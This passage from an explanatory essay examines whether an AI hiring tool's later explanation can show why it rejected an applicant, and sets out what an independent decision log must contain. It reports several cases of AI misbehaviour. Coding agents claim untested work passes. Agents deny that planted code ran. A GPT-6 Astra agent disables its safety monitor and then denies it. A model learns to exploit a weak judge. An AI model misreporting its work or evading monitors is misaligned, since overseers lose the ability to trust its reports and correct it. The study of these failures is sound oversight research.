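The hiring model probably didn't need a long calculation to count an employment gap against a candidate. This case is more like the professor's hint than the donkey puzzle, because the model can go straight from seeing the gap to rejecting the candidate. METR's result would be more relevant if the model had needed, for example, to add up overlapping periods of employment to see whether a candidate had the required ten years.

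### When only a summary or the answer survives

Reasoning text can reveal things that the answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared reasoning text with answers in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced an open model. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning text in 55.4% of cases, and in neither place in 11.8%. Young made a similar comparison by searching for keywords such as "professor". In influenced cases, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning text contained them 93% of the time, and its answers never did.

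Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. But the prompt asked them only to select one option, and a model that answers with little more than a letter has no reason to mention a professor. Either way, a company that saves only the answers loses most of the acknowledgements, and it loses all of them if its hiring tool outputs a single word.

Many companies cannot save the full reasoning text because the model's provider does not release it. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for finding errors in reasoning text, lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as providers that show it in full to users and developers. OpenAI releases only summaries. According to the paper, providers summarize partly to avoid overloading readers and partly to keep sensitive reasoning from leaking. A provider may therefore have good reasons to leave out a passage that mattered to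 the answer.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of how OpenAI models assessed 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, found that the summaries of the models' reasoning were often empty. It scored only the models' written assessments, because a summary is "at most a compressed, possibly unfaithful digest" of the reasoning. METR's detection rates come from reading the reasoning text itself and might not hold for summaries. If a summary of the March reasoning did not mention the employment gap, the model might not have written about it, or the provider's software might have cut it.

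### Agents' reports on their own work

An agent's closing report describes actions rather than reasons, so it is easier to check. The software that runs the agent, not the model, records each tool call as it happens. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) used such logs to study 5,851 sessions in which coding agents worked for real developers. The agents made 355,942 tool calls, such as reading files, editing them and running commands.

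On average, the claims in a closing report referred to 9.4% of the actions in the session. A low percentage is expected, because the median session had 59 actions, the median report made four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. Even a perfectly accurate report with four claims could account for at most 4 of 59 actions, or 7%. A report that listed every file the agent had opened would also be tedious to read.

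The researchers also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading, writing or running commands. The lists had an average F1 score of 0.20, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction and missing or wrong entries lower the score. A developer with only the report would therefore know little about how the agent had worked. Reports were about equally incomplete whether or not the developer later had to correct the agent's code, with a difference of 1.6 percentage points.

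*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) argues for judging an agent's report by how well a reader can tell from it where the task stands, not only by which actions it mentions. That seems a better standard for a developer who has to continue the work, but someone investigating a disputed action still needs to know whether it happened.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also checked how many of the claims were true. They used fixed rules to match some claims to the log, for instance by file name, and a language model to judge most of the rest. To check the model, they judged 99 of the same claims by hand without seeing its verdicts.

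| | Model: supported by the log | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 |
| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The two agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 55.6%. Given how often each chose "supported", they would have agreed on 45.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved, is (55.6 − 45.5) / (100 − 45.5), or about 0.185. That is too low for the model's verdicts to be usable, and most of the model's errors favoured the agent.

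The model judged 35.3% of the claims in the whole collection to be unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude only that the true rate is probably higher. The hand-checked sample doesn't give the rate either, because it contained only claims that the rules could not match, and the researchers chose them to cover each type of verdict. The study therefore doesn't establish how often the reports are false, although it does show how little they cover.

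The sample does contain clear examples of unsupported claims. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported pushing its changes to a shared repository, but its log ended with a check of which files had changed. In both cases the developer could have caught the error by reading the log, but not from the report alone.

The study also reports that agents' accounts drift towards their plans. The researchers took the share of a report's steps that appeared, in the same order, in the agent's stated plan, and subtracted the share that appeared in the log. This difference rose as the agent departed further from its plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Part of the correlation is built into the measure, because when the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan is also in the log,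 and the difference cannot be above zero. But that does not explain why reports resembled the plan more than the log when agents had largely abandoned the plan. A developer who reads that an agent edited a file and then tested it may be reading what the agent had intended to do.

A report can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security audit by GPT-5.6-terra, which never opened 25 of the 100 files. Its report listed what the review had covered but did not mention the unopened files, so a client would have had no reason to look at them. The audit missed two of the four defects that the researchers had planted, but the unopened files were not the cause, because the agent had read all four files containing the defects.

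### Denials that other records contradict

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in folders containing a planted file named after a program component the agents were likely to use. If an agent ran certain commands, the computer loaded the planted file and executed its code. Separate monitoring software recorded each time this happened.

The code ran in 62 trials. In 46 of them the agent wrote at some point that it had noticed a risk, but only 13 closing reports mentioned the security issue. Three of those 13 denied that the code had run, although the monitoring software had recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. In the trial with 19 executions, the model GLM-5.3 reported that the planted file had never run. The agent may not have known that its own commands had triggered the file, which would make the denial a mistake rather than a lie, but either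 way the report would have misled anyone relying on it.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a similar denial from its own operations. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its safety monitor while copying code from another project, then told the human programmer that it had not.

People who doubt a report often ask the agent about it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collects cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was inaccurate or unsupported. Such admissions are a convenient way to find suspect reports, but they are weak proof on their own, since ChatGPT also apologised for the giraffe chief executive. If an agent gives in to a mistaken challenge, the admission is false and the original claim was right, and only the log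 can settle whether that happened.

The same paper suggests that training may contribute to inaccurate reports. Developers can reward working code and completed tasks more easily than honest reporting, and models that grade agents' work may be swayed by a confident closing statement.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to make such admissions more reliable by rewarding them separately. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the company's experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, OpenAI uses a system message to request a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. During training, another model scores the confession only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting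 that it cheated.

In one example, a user asked for a letter with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" after its first sentence, which had 11 words. In its confession, it wrote that the sentence did not appear to have 12 words and that it had failed to meet the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and did not confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all test cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations it left unconfessed depends on how often it broke instructions. Hypothetically, if it had broken them in 20% of cases, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed, and if it had broken them in 60%, about 7%. The model also sometimes confessed to violations when it had complied. OpenAI attributes most of the errors to confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions,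 rather than an attempt to mislead.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge that the model could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end, it confessed to nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth, with evidence, is usually easier than inventing a story that will pass the judge.

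This is plausible for word counts, which a judge can check against the letter, but less convincing for a hiring decision. If a model writes that it ignored the employment gap, a judge that sees only the instructions, the CV and the "no" cannot check the statement, and may reward whichever confession is most plausible. Confessions also cover whether the model followed its instructions, while OpenAI itself points to reasoning text for how a model reached an answer. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept.

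### If the March text had survived

If the hiring tool had saved the model's full reasoning text in March, the applicant would have much better evidence than the September reply. The model that made the decision would have written that text with the employer's instructions and the CV in its context, before anyone had asked for a justification. If the model had written that the employment gap counted against the applicant, that would be a strong reason to investigate. Text that discussed only experience would be weaker evidence in the company's favor, because models often leave out a cue that changed their answer.

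In either case, the text would be the model's own statement about the application and could cover only what reached its context. If the file converter had lost the second page of the CV, the model could have faithfully given "too little experience" as its reason, and a reader of its reasoning would not have learned that the page was missing.

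## What an explanation proves when nothing was recorded

In the hiring case, only the rejection itself survives from March. The argument that the September reply, "too little experience", proves very little about its cause runs as follows:

1. An explanation is evidence for a cause only if the model would be less likely to give it had the cause been different.
2. How much less likely depends on the input, model version and configuration behind the original output, and on what the system giving the explanation can still draw on.
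3. If nobody kept the input, version and configuration, nobody can measure that difference, and there is no good reason to assume it has any particular size.
4. The explanation therefore remains a hypothesis about the cause.

The explanation may still be true. A shortage of experience may well have decided the case, but the September reply adds little to whatever reason there already was to think so, because the model would probably have given the same reply either way.

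Readers can't assume that a model is more likely to name a factor that influenced its output than one that didn't. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment with a planted expert opinion, Qwen3-8B's explanations mentioned the expert in 3.12% of cases where the model had followed the opinion and in 16.70% of cases where it had resisted, apparently because it often brought up the opinion to disagree with it. In this experiment, a mention of the expert was therefore evidence that the opinion had not swayed the model.

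### Putting numbers on the argument

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief. For two rival causes, it reads:

odds after the explanation = odds before × P(explanation if experience decided) / P(explanation if the gap decided)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that either the lack of experience or the employment gap decided the case, that the two were equally likely beforehand, and that the following invented probabilities are correct.

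If experience was the cause, the system answers "experience" with probability 0.9. If the gap was the cause, it still answers "experience" with probability 0.8, because that is the more presentable reason. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so the answer raises the probability that experience was the cause from 0.5 to 0.53. If the system answered "experience" with probability only 0.2 when the gap was the cause, the ratio would be 4.5 and the probability would rise to 0.82. How much the answer should change the recruiter's belief therefore depends on how often the system would give it when the gap was the cause, and the answer contains no information about that.

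Now suppose the recruiter isn't sure whether the system's answer depends on what caused the March decision. There is a 0.3 chance that it does, in which case the system answers "experience" with probability 0.9 if experience decided and 0.2 if the gap did. Otherwise it answers "experience" with probability 0.8 whatever the cause. The overall probability of that answer is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.83 if experience decided, and 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62 if the gap did.

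| Assumption about the system asked | P("experience") if experience decided | P("experience") if the gap decided | Likelihood ratio | Belief in experience, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "experience" almost regardless | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 0.53 |
| Usually names the real cause | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.50 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 chance that it has the good link | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1.34 | 0.57 |

Measured likelihood ratios are rare, because someone has to know the cause of the output in advance. Eftekharizadeh's smallest Qwen model, Qwen3-1.7B, mentioned the expert in 1.84% of the cases where it had followed the expert's opinion and 1.12% of those where it had resisted. A mention would therefore raise the probability that the model had followed the expert from 0.50 to 0.62. But about 98% of the explanations didn't mention the expert, and the likelihood ratio for those is 98.16/98.88, which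 leaves the probability at 0.50. A hiring tool's explanations could be more or less informative than this small model's, but nobody can find out which without the March records.

A 0.3 chance of a good link may be too high for the September system. What happened in March can affect its reply only through what has survived, which is the rejection and perhaps the CV. *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* (Sober and Steel, 2013) discusses a general result called the Data Processing Inequality. If the past affects the present only through some intermediate state, the present cannot carry more information about the past than that state did. A recruiter who had already taken full account of the rejection and the CV would therefore learn nothing about March from the reply, and the likelihood ratio would be exactly 1. Few recruiters read that thoroughly, so the reply might still help them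 notice something they had missed.

The main exception is that the new model may share habits with the old one, perhaps because the supplier trained both on similar data. In that case, how it weighs the CV is a hint of how the old model did. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) suggests how weak that hint can be. Siddiqui had earlier collected four models' approve-or-decline decisions on 50 cases, and Ku compared those of Llama 3.3 70B with those of GPT-OSS 120B, which the hosting company Groq recommends as its replacement. The replacement reversed 19 of the 50 decisions, 18 of them from "approve" to "decline". The two models ran with different output length limits and reasoning settings, so the weights may not account for all the reversals. Settings could also differ in the recruiter's case, since nobody recorded the ones used in March.

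### One "no", many possible histories

The calculations so far have included only two possible causes. A real rejection could have many more. The invented histories below all end in the same "no".

| What the model received | What happened | What would have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The full CV and a requirement of ten years' experience | The applicant had seven | Three more years |
| The full CV and a preference for continuous employment | The gap counted against the applicant | No gap |
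| Only the first page of the CV | The model never saw the earlier jobs | A working file converter |
| The full CV | "Yes" had a probability of 0.6, but the software drew "no" | Another draw |

In the last case, no single fact in the file determined the decision. A different model version or temperature could produce more variants of each.

Counting shows why an output can't identify the one history that produced it. Small models such as GPT-2 have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 127 trillion different three-token inputs. If the only possible outputs are "yes" and "no", at least one of them must follow from more than 63 trillion of those inputs. A longer output rules out more inputs but may still not identify the prompt. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict text backwards, from a response to the prompt before it. Given a single response, the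 model can produce several different prompts that all lead to similar responses.

With richer data, the original input can sometimes be recovered. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir and colleagues (2025) recover hidden prompts from the probabilities a model assigns to its possible next tokens. In one case, their method raised the rate of exact recovery from 17% to 60%.

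A company that kept only the answers doesn't have the model's output probabilities. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters, using a tiny model with 33 million weights and random inputs of one to three tokens. With the full probabilities, their search found the exact input at least 94% of the time. With only the output text, it found the input 0.7% of the time for one-token outputs and 16.7% of the time for 100-token outputs.

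Even with the probabilities, exact recovery of longer, ten-token inputs fell to 13.6% for the tiny model and to 0.3% or less for four larger ones. A prompt containing a CV and a job advertisement runs to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the search also requires the model's weights. Anyone who "reconstructs" the March prompt from the word "no" will have written a plausible prompt, which is no better as evidence than the plausible explanation.

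### General tendencies and a single decision

The strongest evidence for self-explanations comes from Mayne and colleagues, who found that the explanations helped observers predict the behaviour of all 18 models they tested. This is a good reason to expect a likelihood ratio above 1 from a similar model that still has the question in its context. It doesn't give the ratio for one reply about one applicant, and Mayne and colleagues warn that an average-case measure may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

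Courts have long had to judge whether a general tendency explains a single case. Dawid and Musio's *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) describes a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them type 2 diabetes. They had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court held that the general claim deserved consideration only for the highest dose, 80 mg, and that the women in the two test cases had not shown that Lipitor caused their diabetes.

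Dawid and Musio point out that whether a drug caused a particular woman's diabetes is an odd question. Everyone may agree that she took the drug and developed diabetes, so the only unknown is whether one led to the other. The rejected applicant's question is harder to answer because the events themselves are unknown. For example, if the employment gap appeared only on a page that the converter lost, the model never read about it.

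*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) argues that even the best possible data on what a cause tends to do leave some uncertainty about an individual case, expressed as a lower and an upper bound. In the hiring case, again with invented numbers, suppose the March tool rejected 70 of 100 applicants with an employment gap and 60 of 100 otherwise comparable applicants without one. How many of the 70 would have advanced without the gap?

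At least 10 of the 70 rejected applicants would have advanced without the gap, because the number of rejections would have dropped from 70 to 60. At most 40 would have, because only 40 of the 100 applicants would have advanced. The probability that the gap made the difference for one rejected applicant is therefore between 10/70 and 40/70, or 14% to 57%. More applicants would make the two rejection rates more precise but would not close this range. A large enough effect would close it. For example, if the tool had rejected everyone with a gap and nobody without one, both bounds would be 100%, and the general evidence would be enough to conclude that the gap made the difference for any one rejected applicant.

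Audits of hiring models rarely find anything so stark. Arcuschin and colleagues found that names associated with Black applicants shifted the hiring decisions of five models, though the models' reasoning didn't mention it. A similar finding about the March tool would matter a great deal to a regulator and would be a good reason to investigate a particular rejection, but it wouldn't establish what caused that rejection. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) makes the same point about expert witnesses in epidemiology, who can testify only about groups. The relevance of their testimony to an individual is "at best indirect".

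### Asking again

If the system has no link to March, a recruiter who doubts the September reply can't check it by asking ten times and getting the same reason. Suppose the system answers "experience" 80% of the time. The probability of getting that answer ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, whether experience or the gap decided the case. Ten identical replies would therefore leave the recruiter's belief that experience decided it at 0.50.

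Getting the same answer repeatedly does provide some evidence about the system's current state. In Shkolnikov's secret-choice game, the answers changed from one question to the next unless the prompt had stated a choice, in which case they stayed consistent with it. A steady answer therefore suggests that something in the context or the weights is keeping it stable. In September, that could be a thin employment history in the pasted CV, the recruiter's wording, or the model's tendency to cite experience as the reason.

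If the recruiter asks all ten times in one conversation, the earlier replies are in the context. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* reports that a model tends to stick to its own answers when it can see them. Starting a new conversation each time avoids this problem, but the system still has no access to what happened in March.

Varying replies don't prove much either. Ku and Siddiqui use data for which Siddiqui ran each case three times per model at a temperature of zero. For the two Llama models, the wording of the reason changed in 40 of 100 model-case combinations, while the decision changed in only 2. But any difference in wording counted as a change, so many of the changed reasons may have meant the same thing.

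People's consistency is more informative, though researchers disagree about how much. *That's not what you said the first time* reports two experiments in which people tried several times to recall a list. Details they reported inconsistently were less accurate, and people with many inconsistencies were also less accurate about the items they recalled every time. *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, a review of how people judge each other's memories, however, says inconsistencies are now thought to reveal "little or nothing" about the accuracy of the rest of a witness's testimony. Both papers concern people who had seen the list or the event and were trying to remember it.

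### Why people's word counts without a recording

Courts and employers accept people's accounts of their own decisions without requiring a recording, so it may seem unfair to ask more of a model. People do confabulate, as the experiments with stockings and swapped photographs showed, but they can also describe their own choices accurately.

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine attributes, such as size or plot quality. The participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies with homes and 0.57 with films. Other people, who saw all of a participant's choices and earned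 money for accuracy, were worse at estimating that participant's weights. The participants evidently knew something about their choices that observers could not see.

This is a point in favour of testimony, and for a model asked in March, straight after its answer, the comparison would be fairly close. Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations were slightly more useful than those of other models. But Morris and colleagues needed a record of every choice to show that people's reports were accurate. Such research gives a court some basis for estimating how far to trust a witness when no recording exists. The participants in the Morris study also described how they had weighed different factors over 100 choices, which is easier to check, and perhaps easier to know, than why they picked one particular home.

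More importantly, a human witness was there when the decision was made. A recruiter who had rejected the applicant in March might remember frowning at the gap, and a lawyer could ask about details that emails or colleagues could confirm. The September system took no part in the decision, so its reply is closer to an opinion from someone who has read the file. A court that wanted such an opinion would ask what the person had read and would not treat the opinion as an eyewitness account.

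### What the explanation is still good for

A model's stated reason is an easy source of ideas about what to test. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested such reasons directly. The "candidates" were possible answers to a question, each with a short profile. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to work out which film's director died later, and it ruled out *The Hole in the Wall*, saying that the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director had died in 2010, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same place did not change its choice.

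Across 387 such cases from three small models, the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did. Cases in which only the missing fact changed the choice outnumbered cases in which only the irrelevant sentence did by about 3.6 to 1. The effect was not statistically significant with three other models, or when the original three had six options to choose from. In about 32% of the rejections that named a specific missing fact, the profile already contained that fact. These reasons were therefore worth testing, but a person who believed them without testing would often have been wrong.

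Rastogi could run these tests because the models and the profiles were still available. The company could test its present system the same way, by adding experience to a CV or closing a gap and seeing whether the decision changes. That would show what the tool does now, which is useful before it screens the next applicant. To learn about the March decision, the company would need to replay it, which it can't do without a record.

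A reason can also be useful on its merits, whatever produced it. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. For example, a model might set out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. Sarkar similarly suggests that a chatbot asked to explain an answer should state that it cannot explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against the answer, labelled as such. This is often what the user needs. Someone who has asked for a spreadsheet formula mostly wants to know what the formula does, and can check this by trying it.

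Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This matters most when the action relies on the explanation itself. A doctor who looks up the cited test results in the patient's notes can rely on the notes instead. But if a company rewrites its job advertisement because its hiring tool's explanation cited a lack of experience, it is assuming that the explanation correctly describes how the tool made its decision, and it may leave the tool's penalty for employment gaps in place.

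The recruiter can therefore use the September reply to recheck the application. If the CV shows enough experience for the job, the stated reason doesn't justify rejection, and the company should reconsider the applicant without waiting to find out what happened in March. If it doesn't, the company may have a sound reason to turn the applicant down today, but it still couldn't truthfully say that the tool rejected the application in March for that reason.

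## What an independent record must contain and who must keep it

To give the applicant a truthful reason, the company would have needed an independent record from March. Such a record preserves the conditions under which the model output "no", though not the reason itself. An investigator can rule out some explanations by reading the record and test others by running the tool again. If a field is missing, the investigator can't rule out some possible causes.

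### The text that reached the model

The most useful field is the full context exactly as the model received it, including the hidden instructions, retrieved documents and tool results in their original order. An investigator could use it to check within minutes whether the second page of the CV was missing and whether the instructions included a preference for continuous employment, and could not rule out either possibility without it.

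The applicant's original PDF is no substitute, because the model never read it. A link to a prompt template or database entry is no substitute either, because someone may have edited it since. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) sets out what a log of an AI agent's work would need to contain for someone to determine later which step caused a decision. Its requirements include recording any outside information a tool read and when the tool read it. Suppose an agent looked up the applicant's job history in March, when the database had the wrong dates, and someone corrected them in June. Repeating the lookup in September would return the right dates and hide the error.

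### The exact model

The record must include the exact model version as well as the product name. OpenAI's developer documentation uses some model names without a date, such as "gpt-6-astra", and some with one, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". A dated name is more specific, but it is the supplier's label, and customers have to trust the supplier not to change the weights behind it.

The best-known evidence that the model version matters is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), in which Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would give, but accuracy improved on questions that required combining several facts. A change in either direction makes the June model's behaviour poor evidence about a decision made in March.

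A supplier can also change a model's behaviour without training a new one. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, measured how much a model's output probabilities change when a supplier saves money by storing the weights with fewer digits or by quietly running a smaller model. At each token, they compared the probabilities with those of a high-precision reference copy of the advertised model, using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If "no" falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and "yes" rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the distance is 0.1. The table gives the share of tokens at which the distance was greater than 0.1.

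| Advertised model | Usual 16-bit format | 8-bit format | Smaller model in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |

A shift of this size could reverse a close hiring decision, and the customer would see the same product name in all three cases. The experiment measured the effect of such changes, not how often providers make them. Guo and colleagues cite users' complaints that models had become worse while keeping the same name, but these are anecdotes.

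Even an exact record of a model version's name may be of little use once the supplier retires that version, because customers can no longer run it, though the supplier may still have the weights. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, lists changes to the model and withdrawal of the service among the risks of depending on a remote system that one vendor controls. The recommended replacement may produce different decisions in many cases, as Ku's comparison showed. A company that uses an open model can keep its own copy of the weights. A company that rents a model needs a contract that obliges the supplier to preserve the version, and to run it on request, for as long as someone might dispute a decision.

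### Settings, filters and routing

The record should include the temperature and other sampling settings. Without the temperature, an investigator who had the March prompt and knew which weights were used could work out which answer the model favoured, but not how likely the software was to draw the other one. The record should also include the reasoning effort, a setting on many models that controls how much they reason before answering.

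Filters are programs that block or change text on its way to or from the model. Suppose a filter mistook something in the CV for prohibited content and blocked the model's answer, and the hiring tool treated the empty answer as a rejection. The model would have had no reason for the rejection, because it didn't reject the applicant. Without a log of the filter's action, an investigator might spend weeks looking for the cause in the applicant's work history.

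Because a router or a fallback can switch models, the log should name the model that actually answered, not the one the company requested.

Mahale also asks for a description of the system that served the model: the number format, the software versions, the processor type, and whether other users' requests in the same batch could affect the result. If a later run gives a different answer and these details are missing, an investigator cannot tell whether the difference comes from the hiring tool or from the computers running it. The company cannot observe most of these details, so the supplier has to record them.

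### The output and its probabilities

The log should keep the model's raw output, before other software shortens or converts it, and any reasoning text the provider releases. It should also keep the probabilities of the possible tokens where they are available. In the invented case where "yes" had a probability of 0.6 but the software drew "no", a log of the output alone would look the same as if "no" had been almost certain. With the probabilities, the company could see that "yes" was more likely and that the random draw had produced "no".

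Mahale calls the probabilities the most expensive item to record and the one that companies are most likely to bargain away. The cost is trivial for a one-word decision. Guo and colleagues estimate that their method, which stores similar data for every token, needs only about 1 KB per token even for the largest open models, or roughly 300 KB for a 300-token answer. The probabilities need the same protection as the prompt because someone can sometimes use them to recover hidden text, as Nazir and colleagues showed.

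### Times and approvals

A model's "no" becomes a rejection only when a person or another program acts on it. The record should therefore include when each step happened, who approved it and what that person could see. If the recruiter had the CV open for four minutes before confirming the "no", their own judgement may be part of the cause, but it probably isn't if they confirmed 200 rejections in one minute. Without these entries, the company cannot tell whether a person made the decision, which can affect the applicant's legal rights.

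In *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, the consultant Neely (2026) makes a similar point about business transactions, where a dispute starts with who authorised the action and within what limits. Neely describes a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an agent could process refunds under $25. An $18 refund went through, but software outside the model stopped a $40 request, regardless of what the model concluded. A log of such a limit being enforced is good evidence because it doesn't depend on the agent's account.

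Neely considers detailed records excessive for an agent that drafts summaries or books meetings, but would require them for one that spends money, makes commitments for the business or advises customers. Neely does not list rejecting job applicants, but it belongs with these tasks because there, too, someone may later ask to see the record.

### Who writes the log

The model should not write its own log, and an agent should not be able to edit or switch off the software that does. The second condition matters because an agent could disable that software and then deny it, as the GPT-6 Astra agent did when it removed its safety monitor.

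Usually, no single organisation can write the whole record. The company has access to the CV, the prompt its software sends and the recruiter's approval, while the supplier has access to the weights, the routing, the serving software and any instructions or filters it adds. Mahale therefore requires either that one party answer for the complete record, or that everyone involved attach the same identifier to their part and the documentation state who holds what. Otherwise, the company and the supplier could each keep a careful log and still be unable to match them.

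A log that is independent of the model is not necessarily independent of the company, which may want to change it once an applicant complains. Hashes make such changes detectable. A hash function turns text of any length into a short string of characters, and changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different string. The logging software can include the hash of each entry in the calculation for the next:

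hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

If someone alters entry 40, its hash changes, and so does the hash of every later entry. A company that controls the whole log could recalculate all these hashes, so it should regularly send the latest one to an outsider, such as an auditor. If the company then altered an earlier entry, the recalculated hash would not match the one the auditor holds.

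The company could also print a hash of the applicant's record in the rejection letter. For short entries, the software has to add random characters before hashing. Otherwise, anyone could hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. The result, which cryptographers call a commitment, hides the content for now but prevents the company from later presenting different content as the original.

Hashes can expose changes made after they were stored, but not an entry that was false from the start. If the logging software saved the whole CV while the converter passed only one page to the model, every hash would match and the record would still be wrong. The software therefore has to copy the prompt as it is sent to the model, after any conversion.

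### Proving which model ran

A company that rents a model cannot hash weights that it never sees. Guo and colleagues propose a way for the provider to commit to the model without revealing it:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model.
2. For each request, the provider's software stores the scores behind every token choice and returns a hash of those scores with the answer.
3. An auditor sends requests that look like any other user's, and reveals its identity only after it has the answers.
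4. The provider then has to prove how far the stored scores are from those of the committed model on the same text. The proof does not expose the weights.

Checking a random sample is enough to catch a provider that cheats regularly. Suppose it runs a cheaper model for 10% of requests and the test detects only 1% of those answers. Each audit then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, and the chance that 3,000 audits all miss it is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. In experiments on four models, the logging reduced the number of requests the servers could handle by at most 1%. A proof took 400 to 900 times as long as producing the answer, so the method is practical only because very few answers need one.

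This works much better for monitoring a service than for settling one dispute. With thresholds strict enough to avoid false alarms, the test caught 42 to 99% of individual answers from a substituted smaller model, but only 1.3 to 10.3% of those from an 8-bit copy. A one-word "no" would give the test even less to measure than the longer answers in the experiments. Guo and colleagues also assume that the provider cheats to save money, so their method doesn't cover a provider that falsifies one embarrassing record. Although they present the method as needing no trusted hardware, their prototype computes the proofs in a protected area of a processor, which users would have to trust.

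A published hash could still have helped the applicant. If the supplier had published a hash of its March model's weights and kept the weights, a court's expert could later have hashed them and confirmed that they matched the published hash.

### Mahale's specification

Mahale derives twelve requirements from the calculations needed to find out which step caused a decision, and arranges the requirements in three levels, each of which includes the ones before it.

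| Level | What the record must contain | What an investigator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructable | An identifier and order for the steps; the type of each step; its inputs and outputs; the fixed rule that turns the outputs into a decision | Establish what happened, in what order |
| Replayable | The key behind each random draw; the probabilities at each draw; details of the model and serving system; each tool's side effects; outside information the tools read | Change one step and run the rest again under the original conditions |
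| Contestable | Storage for as long as the system's technical documentation; a responsible holder or shared identifier; effects with their direction, and the number of cases where a measure could not be calculated | Defend a finding about the cause, including its uncertainty, against challenge |

According to Mahale, most monitoring tools already reach the first level. In the hiring case, a first-level record would have shown that a page was missing, but not whether the employment gap changed the decision. To learn that, the company would have needed the second level, which no provision of EU law currently requires.

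Some of these items take little work if the developers plan for them. For example, the software can make random draws repeatable by calculating each one from a key that depends only on the run, the step and the repetition. Mahale points out that this takes no extra effort during design but is impossible to add afterwards. Listing each tool's side effects is also easy, and it prevents an investigator who replays the March decision from accidentally sending the applicant a second rejection.

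Nobody has tried Mahale's proposed specification in practice, and its cost estimates come from reasoning, not measurement. Mahale wrote it for agents that take many steps, but a hiring tool that calls a model once and has no other tools could meet most of the requirements by saving one prompt, one set of technical details and one output with its probabilities.

### How long to keep the record

A supplier's default storage period may end long before a dispute begins. OpenAI keeps responses from its main developer interface for 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. The 30-day limit does not apply to responses the developer attaches to a stored conversation. A hiring tool that relied on the default would have lost its March responses by the end of April.

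The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets a longer minimum for systems it classifies as high-risk. Mahale reports that Article 19(1) requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or market them under their own name, to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both requirements cover only logs the organisation controls. For a rejection on 10 March, the minimum would end on 10 September, possibly just before the applicant asked.

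Article 18(1), by contrast, requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years. A general description of the system may therefore be kept twenty times as long as the record of what it did. Mahale proposes keeping both for the same period.

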